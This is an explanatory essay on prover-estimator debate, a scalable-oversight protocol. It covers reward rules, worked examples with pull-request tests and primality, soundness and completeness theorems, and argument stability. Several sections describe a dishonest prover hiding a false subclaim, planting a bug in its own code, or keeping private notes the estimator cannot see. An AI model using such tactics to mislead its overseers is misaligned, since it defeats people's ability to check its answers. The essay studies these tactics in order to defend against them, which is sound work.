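Earlier recursive debates let the opponent choose which subclaim to dispute, or share that choice with the other debater. In the human experiments, Barnes and Christiano considered letting both debaters propose a target and picking one of the proposals at random. A dishonest debater could then stall by steering the debate back to the same question whenever its proposal was picked, so they made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next target. None of these rules helps an honest opponent that doesn't know where the error is.

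In prover-estimator debate, the prover breaks the claim into subclaims and chooses which one to pursue. Before learning that choice, the estimator must commit to a probability for every combination of answers. In a debate over verdicts, letting the prover choose would help a dishonest prover, who could always pick a true subclaim. Here, picking a true subclaim helps only if the estimator has given it too low a probability.

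An honest prover's task is harder than before, because an estimator can attack a sound argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many subclaims at once. If the argument needs nearly all of them to be true, these small doubts add up to a large doubt about the conclusion, yet the prover can gain from the estimator's error on only one subclaim, where the debate ends. The prover must therefore build arguments that survive some doubt about each part, which is why the rules include a limit ρ on how much errors may grow.

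The two roles call for different skills, but the protocol assumes that the debaters know similar things. A much stronger prover could find errors in the estimates that the estimator had no way to avoid. A commenter on the forum post asked what happens if the prover knows where a flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that in training both would be the same model or similar ones.

The estimator also never gives reasons, so it cannot reply to an argument with a counterargument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list that exchange among the features of the 2018 design that theirs lacks. The estimator cannot object that the subclaims, even if all true, do not support the conclusion. The rules assume that correct answers to the subclaims combine into a correct answer to the larger claim. In the human experiments, dishonest debaters did draw misleading conclusions from correct claims, so Barnes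 and Christiano added a question to each round about which answer the claims favoured. Debaters could pursue that question like any other.

The three researchers who corrected the main theorem have since worked with Brown-Cohen on a protocol that returns the choice of target to the challenger. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes this design, in which the prover states a definite answer to every subclaim. The challenger either shows that the conclusion depends too delicately on individual answers, in which case the prover loses, or draws one subclaim at random to pursue. The challenger works out the odds for this draw from the structure of the argument, so it doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. Suppose a majority of three subclaims settles the question, and the prover says all three are true. If the prover's conclusion is false, at least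 two of the subclaims must be false, so a random pick finds a false one at least two times out of three. The combining rule can also reject a decomposition whose logic people cannot easily verify, and the debater who proposed it then loses immediately.

### A debate with three subclaims

Suppose the prover has written a working pull request and supports it with three tests. Each subclaim is that one of the tests is good evidence that the code does what it should. The code counts as working if at least two of the three subclaims are true, and in this example all three are. The judge can assess a single test, so there is one level of decomposition (d = 1).

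For a majority of three, ρ is 1.5. The majority fails only if at least two subclaims are false. If each subclaim is false with probability ε, the expected number of false subclaims is 3ε, so the probability that two or more are false is at most 1.5ε. This makes r = 2/3. The opening reward is r², or about 0.444, and the consistency reward is multiplied by 2/3 in round 1 and by 1 in round 0.

The honest prover answers yes. It says the estimate for every true claim is too low, which doesn't reduce its reward if the estimate is already 1. It then pursues the subclaim whose estimate is furthest from the truth. If the estimator tells the truth, it gives probability 1 to the answer yes and to all three subclaims, and the prover receives only the opening reward of 0.444.

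Now suppose the estimator assigns a probability of 0.6 to the top-level claim. The draw in the opening then matches the prover's answer only 60 percent of the time, so the opening reward averages 0.267 and the estimator is 0.178 better off. The estimator must then estimate probabilities for the three tests.

To stay consistent with its 0.6, the estimator needs a distribution in which the majority fails 40 percent of the time. The distribution that keeps each subclaim's probability closest to the truth has all three subclaims true with probability 0.6, and each of the three possible pairs as the only false subclaims with probability 0.133. Each subclaim is then true with probability 0.733. In round 1, the prover gains 0.267 when the draw gives a majority and loses 0.4 when it does not, which averages to zero. The prover then picks any one of the tests and calls 0.733 too low. The judge finds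 the test good, and the prover receives 1 − 0.733 = 0.267. Its expected total is 0.533.

Alternatively, the estimator can admit the truth about the tests and give all three probability 1. The prover then gets no reward from the judge's ruling, but the consistency check detects that the estimator has changed its position. The draw always gives a majority, so the prover receives 2/3 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.267 in round 1. Its expected total is again 0.533.

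The estimator could also exaggerate further, giving each subclaim 0.6 and the majority only 0.4. The prover called 0.6 too low, so it loses 0.133 on average in round 1. It then gains 0.4 from the judge's ruling, so its total is the same. The table shows the prover's expected reward in each case, rounded to three decimals.

| What the estimator says | Opening | Round 1 | Round 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
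| The truth throughout | 0.444 | 0 | 0 | 0.444 |
| 0.6, then 0.733 for each subclaim | 0.267 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.533 |
| 0.6, then the truth | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0 | 0.533 |
| 0.6, then 0.6 for each subclaim | 0.267 | −0.133 | 0.4 | 0.533 |

The totals agree because r is set to 1/ρ. If the estimator understates each subclaim by e, it can lower the probability of a majority to 1 − 1.5e. The prover then receives 2/3 × (1 − 1.5e − 0.6), which is 0.267 − e, in round 1 and e from the judge's ruling. The estimator loses in the next round whatever it saves in one, so it gains nothing by postponing the correction.

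The estimator would have done better to tell the truth from the start. By making an error at the top, it gains 4/9 of the error in the opening but loses 2/3 of the error afterwards. For an error of 0.4, it gains 0.178 and loses 0.267, a net loss of 0.089. In a deeper debate with the same kind of decomposition at every level, the estimator gains r<sup>d+1</sup>ε from an opening error of ε and loses at least r<sup>d</sup>ε, which is always more because r is less than 1.

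These figures depend on the prover's right to choose the target. Suppose the estimator says 0.6 at the top, and says that the first two tests are both bad with probability 0.4 and the third is certainly good. These estimates are consistent, so round 1 averages zero. The prover picks the first test, says 0.6 is too low and receives 0.4, for a total of 0.667. If the estimator could choose, it would send the judge the third test, where it has made no error. The prover would then receive only 0.267, less than it receives against a truthful estimator, so the estimator would benefit from lying.

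If the prover had answered no against a truthful estimator, it would have received nothing, because the draw in the opening would never match its answer. The later estimates would all be correct, so no call could earn anything either. A right answer therefore earns 0.444 more than a wrong one in this small debate. With ten levels of decomposition and the same ρ, the opening reward falls to about 0.012, but the factor on the judge's ruling is still 1.

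## Why can a dishonest prover not win by hiding the error?

In debate over verdicts, a dishonest prover wins by arranging its argument so that nobody can find the false subclaim. In prover-estimator debate, this tactic gains the prover almost nothing. After the opening, the prover gains only by correcting the estimator, and it cannot reliably do that if it doesn't know which subclaim is false either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result in the soundness half of their main theorem, Theorem 6.1.

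### One false subclaim among ten

A dishonest prover might claim that x, a product of two large primes, is prime. The estimator runs the Miller–Rabin test and gives "yes" a probability of zero, so the prover gets no opening reward.

The prover again splits the possible factors into ten intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor of x. The estimator's joint distribution gives each claim a 1/10 chance of being the only false one. This means x is composite in every case the distribution allows, which agrees with the estimator's opening estimate, so the consistency reward is also zero.

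The prover must now pursue one interval, and the estimator has already given each interval's claim a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover splits the chosen interval into ten more. The estimator now assigns probability 0.9 to all ten subclaims being true, and 0.01 to each being the only false one. These numbers again fit the previous estimate, so the consistency reward averages zero. After six rounds, the estimate for the chosen interval is 99.9999 percent. In debates over verdicts instead of probabilities, the same argument would have won 999,999 times in a million. Here, a prover that calls the estimate too low gains 0.000001 in almost every debate and loses 0.999999 in one debate out of a million, averaging zero.

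With q subclaims, the estimator assigns each a 1/q probability of being false. In their forum summary, Brown-Cohen and Irving explain the result by saying that the prover can guess the direction of the estimator's errors no better than a coin flip. This is slightly imprecise, because the prover here is nearly always right about the direction, even though its average gain is zero.

The case is simple because neither debater knows anything about where the factor is. Suppose instead that the prover has a shortcut showing that the first interval contains no factor. If the estimator still says 90 percent, the prover can pick that interval, call the estimate too low and gain 0.1 every time. To prevent this, the estimator has to raise that estimate to 100 percent and lower the other nine to about 89 percent. It still doesn't need to know where the factor is, but its estimates must account for everything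 the prover could use to bet against them.

### Estimates that no test can refute

The proof makes this requirement precise with a definition from research on prediction. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) ask what it means to give a patient a 70 percent chance of surviving five years, when the patient will either survive or not and nobody can repeat the experiment. They imagine a medical board that audits a prediction program. The board receives patients' files in which the outcomes are either all real or all drawn at random using the program's probabilities. If the board cannot tell which kind of files it has, it has no grounds for rejecting the predictions.

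Let x be a randomly chosen case, z* its true outcome, p(x) the predicted probability, and z an outcome drawn with that probability. A test f looks at a case, an outcome and the prediction, and returns 1 or 0. The predictions are *outcome indistinguishable* for a class of tests if every f in the class satisfies

|P[f(x, z*, p(x)) = 1] − P[f(x, z, p(x)) = 1]| ≤ ε

The definition requires each test to return 1 about equally often on true outcomes and on simulated ones. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible test can tell the two groups apart. Predicting a 50 percent chance of survival for everyone then satisfies the definition, although it is wrong about every patient.

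Indistinguishability is a stricter requirement than calibration. If the board could recognise the survivors from their age, predicting 50 percent for everyone would still be calibrated, since half of all patients survive. But a test that returns 1 for young survivors would return 1 twice as often on the true outcomes as on the simulated ones. Dwork and colleagues prove that indistinguishability is closely equivalent to calibration within every group of cases that the tests can pick out.

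In prover-estimator debate, a case consists of the question, the claim under discussion, its subclaims and the estimator's previous estimate. An outcome assigns true or false to each of the q subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let a test return any number between −1 and 1. They require its average on the true answers to differ by less than a tolerance δ from its average on answers drawn from the estimator's distribution.

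The class contains every test that a small computation can carry out with a few calls to the prover's strategy. This includes the prover's bets, because choosing a subclaim, calling its estimate too low and collecting the difference is a calculation with a numerical result. If the prover had a bet that paid well on average, it would distinguish the true answers from the simulated ones.

### Building the estimates step by step

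To show that such estimates exist, the proof holds the prover's strategy fixed and describes a procedure, Algorithm 1, for constructing them:

1. For every case, give all 2<sup>q</sup> combinations of answers the same probability.
2. Look for a test whose average on the true answers differs by δ or more from its average on answers drawn from the current estimates. If there is none, stop.
3. Otherwise, adjust the probability of each combination in proportion to the test's value on it. If the true answers scored higher on the test, raise the combinations with high values, and if they scored lower, do the opposite.
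4. The adjusted numbers may be negative or fail to add up to 1, so replace them with the closest valid set of probabilities. Then go back to step 2.

This is a form of *online gradient descent*, which repeatedly takes a small step to reduce the current error, even if the error measure changes between steps. Here the measure changes whenever the procedure finds a different test.

For example, suppose a code review covers a large body of code in which half the functions are short and half are long. All the short ones work. Half the long ones also work, but no available test can identify which. Each function has one subclaim, that it works, and δ is 0.1.

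The estimates start at 50 percent for every function. One test returns 1 if a function is short and works, and 0 otherwise. It averages 0.5 on the true answers and 0.25 on the simulated ones, so the gap is 0.25. With a step size of 0.05, the first adjustment raises the estimate for short functions from 50 to 52.5 percent. After 13 adjustments, the estimate is 82.5 percent and the gap is 0.0875, which is within the tolerance. If this was the only useful test, the procedure stops. The estimate for long functions is still 50 percent because no test justified changing it.

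The procedure must stop because every adjustment brings the estimates closer to the truth, and they start at a limited distance from it. To measure this distance, add up the squared differences between the estimated and true probabilities of all the combinations, and average the result over cases. With uniform estimates it is less than 1. A step of size s changes it as follows:

new distance ≤ old distance − 2sδ + s² · 2<sup>q</sup>

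The middle term is the progress from following a test with a gap of at least δ, and the last term allows for overshooting. Step 4 cannot undo the progress, because the truth is itself a valid set of probabilities. Choosing s = δ/2<sup>q</sup> reduces the distance by at least δ²/2<sup>q</sup> with each adjustment, so there can be at most 2<sup>q</sup>/δ² adjustments. This limit is 200 in the code example, where only 13 adjustments were needed, and 800 for three subclaims with the same tolerance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use steps that shrink over time, which gives a limit nine times as high.

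Neither limit depends on how hard it is to find the true answers. An estimator for claims that would take centuries to settle needs no more adjustments than an estimator for easy ones. The estimator only has to pass the tests the prover can run, and the prover's limited computing power restricts those tests.

### What the prover can still earn

The proof gives the estimator a distribution of this kind in every round and then adds up what the prover can gain.

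At the end of the debate, the prover bets on the judge's ruling against the estimate p<sub>0</sub>. If the ruling were a random draw from the estimator's distribution, the bet would average zero whichever direction the prover chose. The ruling is actually the true answer, but the distribution passes a set of tests that includes this bet, so using the true answer changes the bet's average by less than δ. This step requires the ruling to match the correct answer that the estimator was predicting. Cross-examination ensures this because the copy of the prover that supplies the last details has no information about which claim is in dispute.

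In each earlier round, the prover bets on the consistency check, which compares the previous estimate with answers drawn from the estimator's new distribution. In the proof, replacing the drawn answers with the true ones changes the prover's average reward by less than δ. Correct answers to the subclaims give the correct answer to the larger claim, so after the replacement the prover is betting on the truth against the previous estimate. That bet earns less than δ on average, for the same reason as the bet on the judge's ruling. The prover therefore gains less than 2δ per round on average.

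The opening reward remains. The prover receives 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> if a draw from the estimator's opening estimate matches its answer. Replacing the draw with the correct answer again changes the average by less than δ, and the prover then receives the reward exactly when its answer is right. Adding everything up gives the soundness guarantee. For every prover strategy A there is an estimator B such that

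E[V<sup>A,B</sup>(x)] ≤ P[A(x) = L(x)] / ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η

Here V is the prover's total reward, x is a random question, A(x) is the prover's answer and L(x) is the right answer. The allowance η covers the small gains from all the rounds, roughly 2dδ in total. Apart from η, the prover can increase its reward only by answering more questions correctly.

In the debate about three tests of a pull request, the opening reward was 0.444. A prover that answers 90 percent of such questions correctly can earn at most 0.4 plus η. If η is 0.01, that limit is 0.41, less than the 0.444 that a fully honest prover can secure when its arguments are stable. But a prover that answers 99 percent correctly could earn up to 0.45, so the guarantee does not rule out earning more by lying about one question in a hundred. The designer needs a smaller η to discourage rarer lies.

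The bound holds however the prover breaks down its claims, even if the subclaims are impossible to answer and the conclusion depends delicately on every one of them.

### How large the estimator has to be

The proof measures the estimator as a circuit, a fixed network of elementary operations, each of which may be a call to the prover's strategy. Its size is at most of the order of

q · 2<sup>3q</sup> · n · d² / η²

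where n is the length of the question in bits. The factor 2<sup>3q</sup> is there because the estimator works with every combination of answers. The number of adjustments grows with 2<sup>q</sup>, each adjustment changes 2<sup>q</sup> probabilities, and the proof allows another factor of 2<sup>q</sup> for writing out the whole distribution. The factor is 512 for three subclaims, 32,768 for five and about 134 million for nine. The d² comes from dividing the allowance η among the rounds.

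This upper limit has to cover every possible prover. In the primality example with ten intervals, 2<sup>3q</sup> exceeds a billion, but the estimator only has to write down the same simple pattern in each round.

Halving η quadruples the size limit, and deep debates need a very small η. With ρ = 1.5 and ten levels of decomposition, the opening reward is only about 0.012, so an allowance of 0.01 would let the prover lie about most questions. In Theorem 6.2, which covers training that reaches an equilibrium, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore set η to ε/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>. Together with the completeness theorem, this keeps the share of wrong answers below 5ε. For a fixed ε, going from one level to ten makes the size limit about 148,000 times larger.

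For large d, each extra level multiplies the limit by about ρ² and the number of claims in the complete tree by q. The estimator therefore needs less computation than expanding the whole tree only if ρ² is less than q and the debate is deep enough. For a majority of three, ρ² is 1.5² = 2.25, which is less than q = 3, but because the limit also has a factor of d², the debate needs more than twenty levels before the estimator saves computation.

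*Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extended outcome indistinguishability to outcomes with many possible values. The computation its method needs grows less steeply with the number of combinations, but it also grows with the logarithm of the number of possible tests. For debaters that are neural networks, this logarithm is about as large as the number of weights. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their algorithm to avoid this growth and accepted a steeper dependence on q, which they keep small.

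The size limit also depends on what the prover can see. In the proof, the prover sees only the estimator's numbers for the case under discussion. Dwork and colleagues also studied auditors who can query a predictor about any other case. A predictor that passes these audits may have to be vastly larger, because the auditor can check the predictor's answers to hard questions against its answers to easier ones. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient predictor can pass in some settings.

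### Nobody can run the procedure

Step 2 of the procedure compares the current estimates with the true answers. If a designer had these answers for all the subclaims, there would be no need for debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that nobody can run the procedure, since finding the true answers can take exponential time. They use it only to show that an estimator exists and to bound its size. The finished estimator does not need the true answers, because its circuit contains the complete list of adjustments.

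The original research on prediction does not have this problem because a hospital eventually learns which patients survived, and Dwork and colleagues can run a similar procedure on those records. In a debate about an obfuscated argument, nobody learns the truth of most subclaims, so training would have to find a good estimator from the rewards alone.

The theorem's proof fixes the prover's strategy first and then constructs an estimator for it, so a prover that changes its strategy may require a new estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover during training.

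Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that debate theory in general has this gap, because a proof that a winning strategy exists does not show that a learner can find it. They study debaters who face a series of questions without knowing exactly which arguments the judge accepts, and who see only the judge's verdict after each debate. In some of these problems, debaters who compete never learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

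Mistakes by the judge make learning much harder. For example, Lechner and colleagues construct problems that debaters can learn with ten mistakes if the judge is always right. Each wrong verdict can add on the order of ten more. Their debates end in yes-or-no verdicts, so these numbers don't apply to prover-estimator debate. But the missing step is the same, and in Guan and Hou's training experiment, the theory's incentives did not reliably produce the behaviour it predicts.

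### Protection on average

The soundness guarantee holds on average over questions drawn from a fixed distribution. A bet worth 0.9 on one question in a thousand adds only 0.0009 to a prover's average reward, so an estimator with an allowance of 0.01 need not correct for it. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out successful lies on rare questions, and it gives no guarantee for a set of questions unlike the one used to construct the estimator.

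Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the payoff in one debate is only imperfectly correlated with correctness. Training can tolerate this, but someone who wants to check a single important answer gets much weaker protection. The researchers believe that no protocol of this kind can avoid relying on averages, but they have not proved it.

The estimates also don't have to be close to the truth. Dwork and colleagues warn that their method can produce an incorrect model that no efficient inspection would expose. In the code example, the estimator assigns 50 percent to every long function, including the ones that certainly fail. Two estimators can also both pass when one assigns 60 percent to a claim and the other assigns 70 percent to the same claim. The theorem protects the estimator from losing its bets, but it doesn't ensure that the user learns how likely a particular claim is.

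### The estimator must know what the prover knows

The estimator can run the prover's strategy before committing to its estimates, so it can see which subclaim the prover would challenge. Suppose the prover has planted a bug in its own code and knows that the seventh of ten subclaims is false. If the estimator gives every subclaim 90 percent, the prover says the seventh estimate is too high and gains 0.9 from the judge's ruling. An estimator that has run the prover's strategy in advance sees this choice, which reveals what the prover knows, and lowers that estimate. It repeats this process until the prover has no profitable bet left.

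This works only if the rehearsal reproduces everything the prover relies on. In the formal model it does, because a strategy depends only on the question and the messages so far, and the estimator has access to both. But a real prover might have private notes from when it wrote the code. A copy without those notes would lack the information about the bug, so its choices would reveal nothing about it.

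In answering the forum question about a prover who knows where the flaw is, Irving assumed that the debaters have access to the same heuristics, which the paper represents as a set of functions that both can call. The commenter, Gurkenglas, replied that there were probably good reasons to assume that a prover cannot hide a flaw, but that nobody had spelled them out. Irving conceded that the assumption had become so familiar to the authors that they had failed to state it.

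Irving thinks a prover should be unable to hide things if the two models are similar and the estimator can read the prover's thoughts or the context it works from. He concluded that any result like this needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows". Theorem 6.1 assumes this guarantee. Using two copies of one model makes the assumption more plausible, but the estimator would also need access to the prover's working, and the proof does not show how to check that this working is complete.

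*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) doubts that the two AI systems in a debate will realistically be equally able, and studies proofs by a single system instead. These proofs have their own restrictions. For example, one version requires the final result to stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements or other outside answers it uses are wrong.

*Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) raises the opposite worry, that debaters with the same knowledge cannot learn anything from each other. Young represents each model's knowledge as a set of directions in a geometric space and asks how good an answer the two can reach together. If their knowledge is identical, debate does no better than a single model that criticises its own answers. But this analysis assumes that a fixed rule scores every answer accurately, so it leaves out the problem that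 soundness addresses, a judge who cannot recognise a bad answer. An estimator that knows only what the prover knows can still help such a judge, because it has an incentive to reveal doubts that the prover would hide.

Barnes raised a more basic objection to relying on soundness. When Jacob Pfau asked in the forum discussion whether Barnes doubted the practical value of proving only that a small estimator exists, Barnes replied that obfuscation had always been a problem of completeness, since a judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every suspect argument, including the correct ones. Barnes did not think the new protocol solved the examples in the original post on obfuscated arguments. The limit on a dishonest prover's reward is useful only if an honest prover can get a higher reward, and Theorem 6.1 guarantees this only for arguments that can withstand small doubts about their parts.

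## How stable must an argument be for an honest prover to win?

An estimator protects itself against an obfuscated argument by giving each of many subclaims a small probability of being false. It can do the same to a correct argument. Suppose the prover offers a proof with ten correct steps, and the conclusion needs every step. A dishonest estimator gives the conclusion a probability of zero and says that exactly one step is false, with a one in ten chance that it is any given step. An honest estimator gave the same numbers for the ten intervals in the primality example, and they are just as consistent here.

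The honest prover knows that all ten steps are correct. It picks one, says the 90 percent estimate is too low, and gains 0.1. If the step is too large for the judge, the prover has to support it with ten smaller steps, the estimator spreads the remaining doubt over those, and the gain falls to 0.01. After six levels, the honest prover gains one millionth in every debate. The dishonest prover in the primality example gained one millionth in every debate except about one in a million, when it lost nearly 1. The honest prover does slightly better on average, but it would take about a million training debates for any difference to show up.

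Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee the honest prover a useful reward only if small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up too quickly. The number ρ measures how quickly they add up.

### A definition of stability

Take a claim with q subclaims. Let M be the rule that combines their answers, z* the correct answers, and z a combination of answers drawn from the estimator's distribution. The decomposition is *ρ-stable* if every possible distribution satisfies

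P[M(z) ≠ M(z*)] ≤ ρ · max<sub>i</sub> P[z<sub>i</sub> ≠ z*<sub>i</sub>]

The left side is the probability that the estimator assigns to the wrong conclusion. The right side is ρ times its largest error on any single subclaim. The condition covers every distribution, including those in which several subclaims always fail together, because a dishonest estimator may state any distribution. The constant K in doubly-efficient debate plays a similar role, but it describes a whole program rather than one level of an argument, as ρ does.

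Stability depends on the correct answers as well as on the rule. If a claim requires all ten of its subclaims and all ten are true, ρ is 10. If one subclaim is false, ρ is only 1, because the estimator must give that subclaim at least as high a probability as the claim itself. The values are reversed for a claim that needs only one true subclaim, such as "one of these ten numbers divides x". Here ρ is 1 when the claim is true and 10 when it is false, so exhibiting a factor is a much more stable argument than ruling out all ten candidates.

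### What an honest prover can count on

The completeness half of Theorem 6.1 requires the prover to have a ρ-stable decomposition at every level and to know the correct answer to every subclaim in that decomposition. The prover then has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> on average against every estimator, however much computation the estimator uses. This average is over the random draws within a debate, so the guarantee holds for each question that meets the conditions, whereas the soundness guarantee only holds on average over many questions.

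The second condition is *provability by the prover*, which means that an honest prover must know the correct answers, but only for its own decomposition. It needs them to call each estimate too high or too low, to find the subclaim with the worst estimate, and to give the judge the last details. A prover that correctly says a large number is composite would fail this condition if it divided the possible factors into intervals, because it doesn't know which interval contains one. It would have to argue another way, such as from the proof that the primality test works. The condition doesn't require the prover to work through the whole tree. With three subclaims per claim and five levels, the prover evaluates 15 subclaims during a debate, while the bottom level of the tree has 243 claims.

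The proof tracks the estimator's error from the top of the debate to the bottom. Let e<sub>k</sub> be the distance between the estimate p<sub>k</sub> and the correct answer, so that e<sub>d</sub> is the error on the original question and e<sub>0</sub> is the error on the claim that reaches the judge. The honest prover says the estimate is too low for every true claim and too high for every false one, and always pursues the subclaim with the largest error.

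In round k, the prover bets that the estimator's new distribution will move away from p<sub>k</sub> towards the truth. If the new distribution implied the correct answer with certainty, the bet would pay r<sup>k</sup>e<sub>k</sub>. The distribution may fall short of that, but not by much. Because the prover pursues the worst estimate, no subclaim has an error above e<sub>k−1</sub>, and by stability the distribution is then off by at most ρe<sub>k−1</sub> about the larger claim. The prover's average reward in the round is therefore at least

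r<sup>k</sup>(e<sub>k</sub> − ρe<sub>k−1</sub>) = r<sup>k</sup>e<sub>k</sub> − r<sup>k−1</sup>e<sub>k−1</sub>

The two sides are equal because r = 1/ρ. Whatever the formula subtracts in one round, it adds back in the next. With two levels of decomposition, the rewards from rounds 2, 1 and 0 add up to at least

(r²e<sub>2</sub> − re<sub>1</sub>) + (re<sub>1</sub> − e<sub>0</sub>) + e<sub>0</sub> = r²e<sub>2</sub>

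Round 1 subtracts the bottom-level error, and the judge's ruling in round 0 adds it back in full. With d levels the sum is r<sup>d</sup>e<sub>d</sub>, which depends only on e<sub>d</sub>, the estimator's error about the original question. This is why the three dishonest estimators in the debate about three tests all lost the same amount.

The opening adds r<sup>d+1</sup>(1 − e<sub>d</sub>) on average, since the draw matches the prover's correct answer with probability 1 − e<sub>d</sub>. The total is at least

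r<sup>d+1</sup>(1 − e<sub>d</sub>) + r<sup>d</sup>e<sub>d</sub> = r<sup>d+1</sup> + r<sup>d</sup>(1 − r)e<sub>d</sub>

Since r is less than 1, this is smallest when e<sub>d</sub> is zero. The estimator does best by telling the truth, and the prover then receives r<sup>d+1</sup>, or 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>.

Under the soundness theorem, a prover that always answers wrongly can earn at most the small allowance η. The *reward gap* between always being right and always being wrong is therefore at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> − η. If ρ is large, this gap can be too small for training to detect, which makes the guarantee worthless even when every condition holds.

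### How fragile are ordinary arguments?

To find ρ for a given argument, one can work out the estimator's most economical lie. Suppose a claim needs at least t of its q subclaims and all q are true. To deny the claim, the estimator must suppose that q − t + 1 subclaims fail together. If it spreads the blame evenly, each subclaim is wrong with probability (q − t + 1)/q, so

ρ = q/(q − t + 1)

A proof that needs all ten of its steps has ρ = 10. An argument that still holds if any one of its ten steps fails has ρ = 5, so one spare step halves the fragility. A majority of three has ρ = 1.5.

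Evidence is rarely unanimous. If a share s of the votes in a large majority vote is truly in favour, the estimator must reverse a share s − 1/2 to change the result, and it can spread those reversals over all the favourable votes. Each favourable vote is then wrong with probability (s − 1/2)/s, which gives

ρ = s/(s − 1/2)

This is 2.25 when 90 percent of the votes are in favour, 4 when two thirds are, and 6 when 60 percent are. It grows without limit as the vote approaches a tie.

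Li and colleagues describe an AI social science researcher that must defend a statistical assumption. The judge would accept the assumption if most of the correct, published papers in the field supported it. If two thirds of the papers do, the claim is fairly robust. If only 50 of 99 do, one mistaken paper would reverse the result, and ρ is 50. They think it is natural to rule out such an argument when each step rests on fuzzy human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make a similar comparison with scientific meta-analyses, where researchers often drop one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

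The table shows what the honest prover can count on after five levels of decomposition if every level has the same form.

| Argument at each level | ρ | Guaranteed reward, 1/ρ<sup>6</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three, all true | 1.5 | 0.088 |
| Majority of three, two true | 2 | 0.016 |
| Large majority, 90 percent true | 2.25 | 0.0077 |
| All of three needed, all true | 3 | 0.0014 |
| Large majority, two thirds true | 4 | 0.00024 |
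| Nine of ten needed, all true | 5 | 0.000064 |
| Large majority, 60 percent true | 6 | 0.000021 |
| All of ten needed, all true | 10 | 0.000001 |

An argument with three true subclaims per claim has 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 claims at the bottom after five levels, whether each claim needs a majority of its subclaims or all of them. If a majority is enough, the reward gap is about one part in 1.5<sup>6</sup> ≈ 11.4. If every subclaim is necessary, the gap is one part in 3<sup>6</sup> = 729. That is worse than the 1 in 243 chance of finding a single false bottom claim by picking one at random, so the protocol has no advantage over exhaustive search.

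The difference comes from how many errors a false conclusion requires. In a tree where every claim needs all three of its subclaims, one false claim at the bottom is enough to make the answer wrong. In a tree of three-way majorities, a claim is false only if at least two of its subclaims are false, so a prover who wrongly asserts that everything is true must be wrong about at least 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 of the 243 bottom claims, which is much harder to hide than a single error.

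The whole debate uses a single ρ, so the most fragile step determines the reward. If four levels of an argument are three-way majorities and the fifth is a proof with ten necessary steps, the designer has to set ρ to 10, and the guaranteed reward falls from 0.088 to 0.000001.

### A quantity from complexity theory

ρ turns out to be the same as *fractional block sensitivity*, which complexity theorists use to study how many bits of an input a computer must read to be sure of a function's value. Avishay Tal introduced it in 2013, according to *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026).

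A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims for which reversing every answer would reverse the conclusion. Ordinary block sensitivity is the largest number of non-overlapping sensitive blocks. The fractional version lets blocks overlap but gives each one a weight, and the weights of the blocks containing any one subclaim can add up to at most 1 (*Exact Quantum Algorithms for Composed Boolean Functions*, 2026). Fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight possible under this rule.

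When a claim is decided by a majority of three subclaims and all three are true, any two subclaims form a sensitive block. Any two of these pairs share a subclaim, so the ordinary count is 1. In the fractional version, each of the three pairs can have a weight of 1/2. Each subclaim belongs to two pairs, so its weights add up to the limit of 1, and the total across the three pairs is 1.5.

These weights also describe the estimator's best lie. Scaled to add up to 1, they give the probability that each pair is the false one, which is 1/3. The conclusion is then always wrong, while each subclaim is wrong only two-thirds of the time, a ratio of 1.5. No lie can achieve a better ratio, because any lie can be turned into a set of weights that obeys the limit.

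Finding the best weights is a linear programming problem, and every such problem has a companion, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual assigns weights to individual subclaims instead of blocks and minimizes their total, while requiring every sensitive block to weigh at least 1. The minimum total is again ρ. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the challenger draws a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If the prover's conclusion is wrong, the subclaims it answered wrongly form a sensitive block, which has weight at least 1 out of a total of ρ. The challenger therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ at each level, and reaches the judge with a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>.

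With five levels of three-way majorities and a prover who says that everything is true, one debate has about a 13 percent chance of exposing a false answer. An honest prover with a stable argument never loses under these rules, so a single loss shows that the answer is false. Running 33 debates would catch a false answer with 99 percent probability. If every subclaim were necessary, reaching that probability would take about 1,100 debates.

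This guarantee holds for each question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had believed that a debate protocol of this kind could only offer guarantees on average, but the newer protocol offers a per-question guarantee for the same class of problems. However, under the newer protocol, a prover whose decomposition exceeds the permitted ρ loses even if its answer is correct, whereas in prover-estimator debate a fragile argument only reduces the reward the prover can get.

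If a conclusion would stay the same after any change to a tenth of the answers, ρ is at most 10. Li and colleagues use this bound to show that the robustness condition in *How to Avoid Debate*, applied to a single level of an argument, is a special case of stability.

### The corrected theorem

The first version of the prover-estimator paper, from June 2025, defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. In that version, the estimator went through the subclaims in order, giving each a probability conditional on the answers already drawn for earlier ones. If the prover pursued a subclaim, this conditional probability became the estimate for the next round.

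An example with two subclaims shows how this can hurt an honest estimator. Suppose exactly one is false and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives the first a probability of 50 percent, and a random draw then treats it as true or false. If the draw is "true", the second must be false, so the estimator gives it zero. If the draw is "false", the estimator gives the second 100 percent. But the draw contains no information about the facts, so the second subclaim is still true half the time. A prover that pursues the second subclaim and bets against the estimate gains 1 half the time and loses nothing otherwise, so it earns 0.5 on average without knowing which subclaim is false.

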